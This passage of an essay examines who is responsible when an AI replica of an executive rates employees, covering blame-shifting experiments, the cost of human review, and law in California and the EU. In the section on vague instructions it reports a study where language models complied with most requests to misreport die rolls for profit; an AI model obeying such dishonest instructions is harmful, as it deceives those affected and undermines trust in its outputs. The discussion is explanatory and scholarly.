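The replica can also write an explanation, though it may have invented it, and it has no job or money to lose. Only the employer can do all three. But an employer is an organisation, so unless it gives someone the task, Nadia's complaint may go from Brandt to the personnel department to the builder and back.

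### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that when a learning machine makes a mistake, there may be nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product such as a candle, a user who burns down his house is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. But neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

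This argument partly applies to replicas. Nobody at Brandt's company can look inside the model and find the rule that led it to rate Nadia's file a 2. Tests wouldn't satisfy Matthias, who points out that a good average record doesn't rule out a particular error. But a replica doesn't have to keep learning by trial and error on staff, as the lift does on its passengers. The company can also rerun Nadia's file with the support team's messages added and see whether the rating changes.

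The usual reply is that whoever chose to delegate remains responsible. Brandt's company couldn't predict Nadia's rating of 2, but it could predict that a replica working from sales figures would sometimes miss the reason for a bad quarter, and it took that risk with other people's pay. Matthias accepts something similar when he says the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He also assumes that society can't do without learning machines for jobs such as traffic control, but companies have always evaluated staff without replicas, so they can't claim to need them.

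One difficulty with this reply is that the executive may not have delegated anything, as with Dara AI, which Uber staff built. If the replica misjudges a proposal, the people who built it and relied on it are more responsible than Khosrowshahi, at least until he learns of the problem and lets it continue.

Matthias mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but his principle of control is more convincing about who deserves blame than about who must put things right. If a payroll program underpays Nadia by $500 because of a fault nobody could have foreseen, her employer still owes her $500. Likewise, it owes her an explanation and a corrected rating even if nobody deserves blame for the rating of 2.

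### Blame and the nearest human

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that blame for an accident often falls on the human operator closest to it, even one who had little control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators did make the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters, and other people had designed the misleading controls.

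A manager who signs a replica's draft is in a similar position. She sees a rating of 2 and a fluent paragraph, but nothing in the draft shows that a phone call is missing. If Nadia complains, the company can say that a human approved the rating. The managers and workers who imagined clones in workshops feared this kind of blame. Elish describes a few famous accidents, which can show how such blame arises but not how common it is.

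*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives her account some experimental support. In four studies, about 1,800 people read about a bank's two-member lending team that had done something harmful, such as discriminating against applicants, with no sign of which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 more points of responsibility out of 100 when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human. They saw the AI as having less freedom to choose, which statistically explained part of the effect. The cases were hypothetical, and the researchers hadn't registered their predictions in advance.

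### Experiments on shifting blame

An executive may find it convenient to have someone else make an unpopular decision. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether this protects the person in charge. Students in Zurich played for money in groups of four. The decision-maker could split 20 points equally, give 9 each to himself and a second player and 1 each to the other two, or let the second player choose between these splits. One of the other two could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the rest of the group.

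Decision-makers who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost 1.31, about 70% less, and the second player lost 3.96. Decision-makers seemed to expect this, since 56% delegated when the others could punish them and 17% when they couldn't. In a version with ten rounds, the players who got the smaller share never learned to punish delegators more, and delegation became more common.

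Another version replaced the second player's choice with a die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. Decision-makers who left the choice to the die and got the unfair split lost 2.98 points to punishment, compared with 4.64 for those who chose it themselves. Using the die reduced punishment by only about 36%, perhaps because nobody can punish a die or accuse it of greed. A replica is more like the die than a human deputy, because nobody can punish software either.

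Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, compared delegating to a person with delegating to a machine. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine someone else's pay. The delegate was another participant for some of them and an equally accurate algorithm for the rest. The person affected could raise or lower the chooser's payment by up to 40 points.

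People were fairly generous even after a wrong answer. They gave an average of 8.53 points to choosers who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to those who had delegated to the algorithm. Delegating to a human made little difference (8.26 points, compared with 7.29 for own work). The evidence that delegating to a machine protects choosers more than delegating to a person is weak, though. The result for the algorithm was only just significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues didn't report a test directly comparing the two kinds of delegate.

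Human delegates probably gave more protection in Zurich because they had deliberately taken other people's money. In the German experiment, the delegates had only got a puzzle wrong, and nobody could punish them for it.

In the bank studies, people who worked alongside an AI got more of the responsibility, whereas the German participants had handed a task over to it. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict. If both findings hold in companies, an executive who delegates to a replica may be blamed less, while the manager who works with it is blamed more. Following the replica's advice may not excuse that manager. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?*, Leib, Koebis and Soraperra (2025) found that participants considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed advice from AI than from a human, but punished both equally.

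People may also feel less anger overall when an algorithm makes the decision. Corgnet's *An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals* found in a laboratory experiment that dismissed workers reacted less negatively to an algorithm that automatically dismissed the less productive of two workers than to a human boss who was free to choose which one to dismiss.

### Whether the executive's own name changes this

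No experiment appears to have used a delegate that spoke as the person who delegated to it. Feier and colleagues deliberately gave their algorithm no name or voice. Any claim about how a replica's use of an executive's name affects blame is therefore an inference.

Putting the executive's name on a replica's message probably makes it harder for the executive to shift blame. In Zurich, the losers could see that a separate person had made the choice. If Nadia receives a message that says "I was disappointed" over Brandt's name, and the company hides the replica, she will hold Brandt entirely responsible because she sees nobody else to blame. If the company labels the message, she can distinguish the replica from Brandt, but she also knows that Brandt let it speak for her.

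A replica might, however, draw some blame away from Brandt. Feier and colleagues suggest that people may attribute more guilt to a machine that seems more human. Brandt could also disown the rating by saying that the replica had misjudged what she would think. That might work once, but people can resent an obvious attempt to shift blame. In Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting Blame?* (2018), either the decision-maker or a spokesperson announced how money would be divided. When blame could be shifted, recipients punished both the decision-maker and the spokesperson more if the spokesperson announced an unfair division. Spokespeople were more likely to express regret, which recipients seemed to see as an attempt to shift blame. A replica that expresses regret to Nadia about her rating could make her angrier with Brandt.

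### Vague instructions

Delegating to a machine can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. That share fell to about 75% when they gave a machine an explicit rule for each roll, about 50% when they trained it by choosing example data, and about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were much the same when people could choose whether to delegate.

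The dial let participants get a dishonest result without telling the machine to lie. An executive could do something similar with ratings. Brandt would probably never write "give good salespeople a 3 so we can pay smaller bonuses", but she might tell her replica to keep bonus costs down, which could have the same effect.

A human deputy might object to such an order. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But human agents often refused when asked to cheat fully, even though obeying would have earned them money. Three of the four language models tested complied with 98% of these requests, and the fourth with 79%. An explicit ban on misreporting worked better than a general reminder to be honest. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse blatant requests more often, but they have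 little reason to refuse an instruction to control costs. A company that wants to know who is responsible for a rating therefore has to record the replica's goals and instructions and who set them.

### What the executive's approval achieves

One remedy is for the real executive to approve every rating. If Brandt reads a file closely enough to correct the draft, she has the knowledge and the choice that Matthias requires, and the rating is hers. But if she approves a whole batch without reading that closely, she accepts the blame for judgements she hasn't made and could explain only by repeating the replica's reasons.

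People who see a suggested rating first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. In the Minecraft experiment, human managers who saw the rule-based AI's recommendation first used the intermediate rating much more often than managers who judged alone, which moved their ratings more than a third of the way towards the AI's. They may have been right to move, since managers who judged alone were generous, but the ratings of those who saw the recommendation were no longer an independent check on the software.

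Over-reliance, also called automation bias, occurs when a reviewer accepts the software's answer despite signs that it is wrong. A good replica may encourage this, because someone who has read fifty accurate drafts has little reason to read the next one carefully.

Reviewers who do intervene can also make things worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides that were no better than random. Judges can know things the algorithm doesn't, as Brandt does, but this didn't make most judges' overrides useful. Bail is very different from a performance review, and researchers can compare a bail decision with what the defendant did after release, but they have no such test of whether Nadia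 deserved a 4.

A company could ask reviewers to explain every change, and it could treat new facts differently from impressions. Someone can check a fact such as "I asked her to help the support team." An impression such as "She's better than this" may be true, but it may also reflect friendship, which influenced the experienced managers in an earlier experiment when they had an algorithm's score to work from.

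The number of changes Brandt makes won't show whether she reads the drafts. If she corrects 25 out of 1,000, the replica may have made 25 serious mistakes, or it may have made 50 and she missed half. To find out, the company could plant errors in some drafts, for example by leaving out a known achievement, and count how many she catches before anything goes to staff.

### Ten minutes for each employee

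Careful approval takes a lot of time. For 1,000 employees at ten minutes each:

1,000 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 167 hours

That is more than four 40-hour weeks. If the company rates staff every quarter, the reviews take 667 hours a year, about a third of a 2,000-hour working year. Ten minutes is enough to read a short file and a draft but hardly enough to call anyone about a missing fact. If Brandt spent one minute on each, she would finish in 17 hours, but her approval would be little more than a formality.

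Approving the replica's drafts would take Brandt longer than the reviews she used to write. She reviewed eight people a year at two hours each, or 16 hours in total, while approving 1,000 drafts even once would take about 167 hours. That is 833 hours less than writing all 1,000 reviews herself at an hour each, but no chief executive writes that many. The managers who used to write the other reviews would be the ones to save any time.

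Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Avatar Intelligence*, propose a score for personal AI agents that includes this cost:

score = U − λP

U is the value the agent delivers after its running costs, and λ sets how heavily human supervision counts against that value. P is the work of supervising the agent divided by the work of doing the task without it. When P is above 1, the agent creates more human work than it replaces. Counting only time, Brandt's P is 0.17 compared with writing 1,000 reviews herself, but about 10 compared with writing the eight she used to write.

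Matthias described a similar problem in 2004, writing that if a human expert could check every diagnosis a machine made, nobody would need the machine. That goes too far for replicas, because checking a draft can be quicker than writing one, although reviewers save the most time when they check the least.

### Other ways to divide the work

A company can choose something between approving everything and checking nothing. The table compares some options for 1,000 employees and 100 line managers, using invented but plausible times.

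| Arrangement | Cases | Time per case | Total | Whose time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive approves every draft | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 167 hours | Brandt's |
| Executive reviews only low ratings | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 hours | Brandt's |
| Random audit | 59 | 30 minutes | 30 hours | An independent reviewer's |
| Line managers decide | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 hours | 5 hours for each manager |
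| Appeals | 50 | 2 hours | 100 hours | Someone outside the reporting line |

Reviewing only low ratings directs Brandt's attention to the employees with most to lose, and it would catch Nadia's 2. But when the replica also had the support team's messages, it gave her a 3, which wouldn't trigger a review even though she deserved a 4. Models tend to rate people near the middle of the scale, so many mistakes will look like ordinary ratings. The company could also review unusual cases, but nothing in Nadia's sales figures showed that her quarter was unusual. It would do better to ask all employees whether their file leaves out anything important, and have a person review the files of those who say yes.

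Random audits can find mistakes that nobody has reported, and they extend the testing a company does before release. But they do little for any particular employee. If an audit checks 59 of the 1,000 ratings, Nadia's has a 6% chance of being in the sample. If 50 of the 1,000 are seriously wrong, the audit will find about three and leave the other 47 in place.

A line manager who makes the decision knows the work, can ask about gaps in the file and can explain the result. To avoid anchoring, she should write down her own rating before she sees the replica's. She also needs the time and authority to disagree, or she takes the blame for a system she can't control. Disagreeing may be hard when the draft is written in the chief executive's voice. The company could remove Brandt's name and voice from the draft, but then it would have little reason to use a replica instead of an ordinary AI tool.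 Nadia reports directly to Brandt, so Brandt would rate her, which is manageable for eight people.

An appeal lets an employee get a rating corrected after everyone else has missed the mistake. Brandt shouldn't decide the appeal, because she may want to defend her replica, and neither should anyone who depends on her for promotion. Whoever hears it must be able to question her, since she is the only other witness to the phone call, and to change the rating without her consent. Appeals help only employees who suspect a mistake and dare to complain.

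The most defensible arrangement is probably for line managers to decide, with appeals heard outside the reporting line and audits to catch mistakes nobody reports. The employer should pay for any errors that remain. Brandt would still answer for her own choices, including letting the replica speak in her name, the goals she gave it and how long she let it run after she learned of a problem.

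## Who is answerable in law

If Nadia wants her lost bonus, she will usually have to pursue her employer, in both California and Europe. Whether she would win is less certain. No court appears to have ruled on a replica of an executive, so the answer has to come from rules about human agents, chatbots, hiring software and drivers' accounts.

### Why the law treats a replica as a tool

Agency law governs what happens when one person acts for another. Here the company is the principal and Brandt is its agent, and she rates Nadia on its behalf.

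The law professor Deborah DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that, under American law, an agency relationship exists when one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Both must be legal persons, which include companies and governments. A computer program can't hold rights or owe duties, so the law treats it as the instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. Kleinberger (2011) agrees that a program can't be an agent, even when it works as a go-between.

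This makes it harder for an employer to blame the software. Employers can sometimes avoid liability for harm an employee caused while pursuing his own business, which lawyers call a "frolic". For example, a delivery driver might take the van to visit a friend and hit a cyclist. DeMott points out that a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, even if it fails in a way nobody anticipated. Brandt's company therefore can't argue that the replica was acting for itself when it gave Nadia a 2. Agency law leaves the consequences with the user, despite Matthias's worry that unpredictable machines might leave nobody responsible. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* says a general purpose of the field is to let people act through others without escaping liability for their choices.

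DeMott was writing about much simpler programs, but *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) considers current AI agents and still concludes that they are fundamentally software. Powell, though, expects more autonomous systems to test the rule. Agency law is hard to apply to AI agents partly because it depends on what an agent believes. A human agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes her principal wants. In Desai and Riedl's example, a boss tells his assistant only to get an urgent document to a distant office by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to pick a $150 courier over a $75 postal service, because the choice is reasonable. A replica has no beliefs of this kind for a court to assess, so the court would have to ask what people at the company had approved the replica for.

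### Promises made by a replica

A company may also have to honour a deal that it never authorised. Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes, because of something the company did, that someone may act for it. DeMott describes a man who used a company e-mail address to order old railway cars, although he held no position there. His cheque for $115,757 bounced, and the seller sued the company. The court ruled that an e-mail address shows some connection with a company but not the power to buy railway cars for it. If it did, a night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president. A job title, by contrast, indicates what its holder may do.

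A replica that appears on the company's own system as "Helen Brandt, chief executive" is more like a title than an e-mail address. Strictly, only persons can have apparent authority, so a court might treat the replica's words as the company's own statement. Dara AI is a harder case because Uber's staff built it. But under a related rule in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a person who knows that others may act on a mistaken belief about someone's authority can be liable for not taking reasonable steps to correct it. A company that discovers an unofficial replica would be wise to tell staff that the replica can't make promises for the company.

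The closest actual case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in 2024. Jake Moffatt had booked flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had said that customers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, but another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after the trip. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

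An employee could make a similar argument. Suppose Brandt's replica tells an engineer that the company will pay his moving costs, he spends $3,000 on a removal firm, and the personnel department refuses to reimburse him. Like Moffatt, he relied on a false statement from a company's system. But *Moffatt* is a Canadian small-claims decision about a consumer, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. If the employer had attached a clear disclaimer to the replica, like the one Zapier discussed for the Wade Bot, it could also argue that the engineer shouldn't have relied on the answer.

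The case helps Nadia less, because she lost money through a poor judgement, not through believing the replica. She did rely on Brandt's phone call. A chief executive's title is good evidence that she can waive a sales target, so the call may have committed the company even though nobody recorded it. Nadia would find it hard to prove what Brandt said and that it covered the bonus as well as the target.

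### Whether the builder is liable too

The firm that built a replica can be an agent in law, though the replica itself can't. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is testing this for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. American discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents, and he argued that Workday was one because employers had handed it part of their hiring.

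*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) follows the case through its early rulings. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims about discriminatory effects to continue. She reasoned that, on the facts Mobley alleged, Workday's software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet, whose maker would not become an employer's agent just because the employer used it to filter out everyone over forty.

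In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group claim for age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to break up this group and to refuse wider ones for race, sex, age and disability. The company says it made none of the hiring decisions and that there is no evidence its AI features assessed most of the people who joined. HR Dive reports that Workday has also argued that the age-discrimination statute doesn't protect job applicants from unintended effects. *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in June the company failed to get the claims under California law removed. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027, and the court hasn't decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

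Chang argues that Workday can be an employer's agent even though the employer can't see how its software works. A principal is supposed to control its agent, and he says employers keep the right of control, even if they rarely use it, because they can override a result, switch off a feature or end the contract. He proposes to judge vendors by how much weight their output carries. If recruiters are free to reject a recommendation but almost never do, he would treat it like a decision. Under that test, a firm that runs Brandt's replica for her company could be the company's agent if the ratings feed straight into pay, but a developer that only published the underlying model for anyone to download would not be. This is a scholar's argument from early rulings, and a higher court could reject it. The employer remains liable for its own discrimination whether or not the vendor is its agent.

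*Mobley* concerns only discrimination, so it fits Martin Hale's company better than Brandt's. Hale's replica gives an extra half point to people who started out on building sites, few of whom are women. A woman who lost a promotion could argue that this has a discriminatory effect even if nobody intended it, and the company could answer that site experience makes people better at the job. A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but Chang notes that it left the statute unchanged, so employees can still sue. A manager's approval of each rating wouldn't necessarily protect the company, because courts have held employers liable where a biased recommendation led to someone else's decision.

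### What California's SB 947 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, a year after vetoing an earlier attempt, SB 7 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented it as the first law of its kind in the United States (*Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 July 2027.

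The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, applies to any "automated decision system". This means software that uses statistics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. A replica that rates staff from 1 to 5 clearly qualifies. The employer's duties depend on how far it relies on the output when disciplining or dismissing someone.

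| Reliance on the software | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Sole | Nothing makes this lawful |
| Primary | Have a person corroborate the decision, give the employee written notice and, on request, describe the data about her |
| Less than primary | None of these duties apply |

The Act doesn't define "primarily" or "disciplinary", and employers will be tempted to describe their reliance as less than primary. But in proceedings to enforce the reliance and corroboration rules, once it is clear that the employer used such a system for the decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer that keeps no record of how it reached a decision may struggle to prove either.

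The employer may not use an output if the person reviewing it can't corroborate it, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The reviewer can consult other relevant information, such as personnel files, examples of work or interviews, but she can also corroborate the output using only the data that produced it. In Nadia's case, the reviewer could look at the sales figures, see 8 contracts against a target of 12, and check nothing else.

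The employee must receive the notice, a separate document in plain language, when she learns of the decision. In it, the employer must tell her that it relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output, and must name someone she can contact. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The Act doesn't give her a right to appeal.

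Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the Act, and in court they can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers shortly before the signing, lists reinstatement among the possible remedies. A union contract can waive the Act if it does so explicitly and includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

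Older summaries of the bill describe a stronger law than the one enacted. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed workers' right to sue for damages. They also replaced a copy of the last 12 months of a worker's data with the description, and dropped most references to "deactivation", the usual term for cutting off a platform worker's account. In the summer of 2026, the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* still listed an "independent investigation" among the requirements. The enacted law doesn't require the reviewer to be independent, so the reviewer could be the manager who wants to fire the employee.

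### Whether a replica's opinion is a "managerial evaluation"

The Act's examples of corroborating information include "supervisory or managerial evaluations", and it doesn't expressly require a human to have written them. Suppose a productivity program recommends dismissing Nadia. The reviewer looks for support and finds a review that Brandt's replica wrote in Brandt's name, giving Nadia a rating of 2. If that review counts as a managerial evaluation, one program's output has been used to corroborate another's, and both may be based on the same sales figures.

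The better reading is that the replica's review doesn't count by itself. The Act defines a system's output to include its scores, recommendations and conclusions, which covers the review, and a human is supposed to corroborate such output. In ordinary English, too, a managerial evaluation is one that a manager has made.

An employer could reply that the list only gives examples, so any relevant information will do. It could also argue that a replica that writes a page of prose without a score doesn't produce a "simplified output" and so falls outside the Act. This second argument would be weak if the page recommended dismissal, but stronger if it only described Nadia's work that quarter.

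If Brandt reads the file and adopts the review as her own, it becomes a managerial evaluation even though software drafted it. If she approves it in a batch of 200 without reading it, a court would have to decide whether her signature is enough to make it one. No court has yet interpreted the Act. A cautious employer would record who wrote each document the reviewer used, and have her speak to the employee before the decision, which the Act permits but doesn't require.

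### Automated decisions under European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. These can include decisions about pay. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* summarises the exceptions, which cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. An employer would have trouble showing that a replica is necessary, since companies have long rated staff without one. Consent is also doubtful when an employee fears the consequences of refusing.

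An employer might have a manager sign whatever the replica recommends and then say that the manager decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar problem in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then turned down, and it said that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no effective protection, because the agency could disclaim the decision and the lender couldn't explain the score.

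By analogy, the replica's rating of 2 could itself count as the decision if the personnel department merely converts it into a bonus of zero. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, while Brandt's company both produces the rating and acts on it, so a court might look directly at what the manager did.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had relied solely on automated processing when it deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without speaking to them, as BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains. Uber said a team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the court found no proof that this was much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber couldn't give examples of drivers whom the team had contacted before making a final decision. A lower court had accepted Uber's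 account of human review, Fountain Court notes.

The drivers also won access to information. In a linked case against the ride company Ola, they had asked for their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", WageIndicator reports. Both companies had to disclose such profiling, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information needed to explain a decision. When Uber failed to comply, a court ordered it in October 2023 to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day. Brandt's company would probably have to show Nadia which of her data the replica used, even if the builder considers its methods secret.

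Regulators can impose much larger sums. In 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million over automatic deactivations, some of them for low customer ratings. CNIL, the French authority that helped with the case, reports in *Automated decisions* that the Dutch regulator found no human intervention at all. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the fine covers incidents from 2018 to 2022, and Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations.

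### The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anything goes wrong. It classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to evaluate workers' performance or help decide on promotion or dismissal. An employer that uses such a system must tell workers and their representatives beforehand, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to intervene. An employee can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects her. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but not if they profile people, which includes assessing someone's performance at work. A company that turns a general chatbot into a replica for rating staff may take on the heavier duties of a provider, such as testing and technical documentation.

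An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the model that a replica runs on could alter everyone's ratings, but it is unclear whether that would count as a significant design change.

A separate disclosure duty has applied since August 2026. People must be able to tell that they are interacting with an AI system unless this is obvious, so an employee who chats with Brandt's replica has to know that it isn't Brandt. The rule fits conversations better than documents. If the replica drafts a written review and the personnel department sends it out under Brandt's name, Nadia hasn't interacted with the AI. She may have to rely on the high-risk rules or the GDPR to find out who wrote it.

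The Platform Work Directive is stricter about human decisions but covers far fewer people, because it applies to companies such as delivery and ride-hailing platforms. Witzak explains that a human must make or review decisions with major consequences for working conditions. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, give the deadline for national laws as 2 December 2026, but many countries were running late. Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plan to extend the rules beyond platforms, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, expected the main Czech provisions on 1 January 2027. The directive would protect a courier whom a replica of the founder selected for removal from the platform, but it doesn't cover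 Nadia, who works for an ordinary software company.

### Nadia's dismissal in California and in Europe

Suppose Brandt's company introduces its replica in January 2028, when all these rules should be in force. In April the replica gives Nadia a rating of 2, and she loses a bonus of 8,000 dollars or euros. It gives her another 2 in July, partly because the first one is on her file. In August the personnel department dismisses her, mainly because of the two ratings.

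| What happens | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| The replica criticises her presentation | SB 947 doesn't apply | She must be able to tell that it is AI |
| It rates her 2 | SB 947 doesn't apply | High-risk duties apply, including oversight |
| She loses her bonus | SB 947 probably doesn't apply, but contract and discrimination law do | Article 22 applies if no human really decided |
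| The company dismisses her | Corroboration, notice and a description of her data | Article 22, a right to an explanation and national dismissal law |

The lost bonus is hard to challenge under California's SB 947 because the Act covers discipline and dismissal, not pay. Nadia could argue that the company withheld the bonus as a punishment, but it applied the same formula to everyone. If her contract promises a bonus on certain conditions, she has a better argument, which is that Brandt's phone call changed those conditions.

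SB 947 does apply to the dismissal. Most Californian employees work "at will", so an employer can dismiss them for any lawful reason, even a mistaken one, and an inaccurate rating isn't illegal in itself. The company only has to follow the Act's procedure. Its reviewer confirms the sales figures and Nadia gets her notice. She asks for the description of her data and discovers that it didn't include the support team's messages. She can call the contact named in the notice, but the Act doesn't require the company to reconsider. If the reviewer had read those messages and approved the dismissal anyway, Nadia could complain to the Labor Commissioner that the company used an output its reviewer knew was incomplete. The basic penalty for a violation would be $500, a sixteenth of the bonus.

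In Europe, Nadia can act when she loses the bonus, four months before the dismissal. If nobody seriously considered the rating, she can invoke Article 22 of the GDPR. Where the company relies on contract or consent, she can insist that a person hear her account and review the result. That person could ask Brandt about the phone call and, once Brandt confirmed it, raise the rating to a 4. Without the first 2 on her file, Nadia might never have been dismissed. If the company ignores her, she can complain to the data protection authority or sue for compensation.

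Article 22 also does not protect staff from poor human decisions, and human reviewers often miss what the software missed. If a manager spends twenty minutes on Nadia's file, considers it honestly and agrees with the 2, the decision is still wrong but no longer solely automated. Nadia would then depend on national employment law, which in many European countries requires a good reason for dismissal whatever tools the employer used.

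Most of these rules don't cover informal feedback. If a team drops a proposal after negative feedback from Dara AI, Uber hasn't disciplined anyone or decided anyone's pay. But if this happened often, it could considerably affect someone's career. If managers at Brandt's company instead privately asked her replica to assess employees and fired those it rated poorly, SB 947 and Article 22 could both apply, because calling a recommendation informal doesn't change how much a manager relies on it. But Nadia would first have to find out about the conversation.

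### When the executive leaves

Suppose Brandt leaves to run a competitor. Her authority to act for the company ends with her job, but the ratings she or her replica has already given remain the company's decisions. Nadia's claim is against the company, so it survives Brandt's departure. Proving the phone call may become harder, though Brandt might speak more freely about it.

The replica had no authority of its own, so it had none after Brandt left. The board or the next chief executive could approve the same software for ratings, but they would have to present it as the company's tool, because the company can't truthfully issue new judgements as Brandt's when she has no part in them. However, apparent authority can outlast a real appointment, and it continues until people no longer have good reason to believe in it. If, a week after Brandt leaves, the replica promises a transfer to a remote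 employee who hasn't been told that she has gone, the company may have to answer for the promise. The company should switch the replica off on her last day and tell staff that it has done so.

When the company switches off the replica, it should keep the instructions, drafts and data behind past ratings in case someone like Nadia challenges one. Brandt may want her emails and voice recordings back. In the EU these are her personal data, so she may be able to object to further use. Her contract should settle what happens to these records before anyone builds the replica, especially if the builder plans to train a model on them, because training would be hard to undo.

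Brandt's departure also affects how the company can corroborate dismissals in California. While she is chief executive, she can read a review her replica drafted and adopt it as her own managerial evaluation. If the replica keeps writing reviews after she leaves, another manager would have to study the evidence and issue the judgement in his own name.
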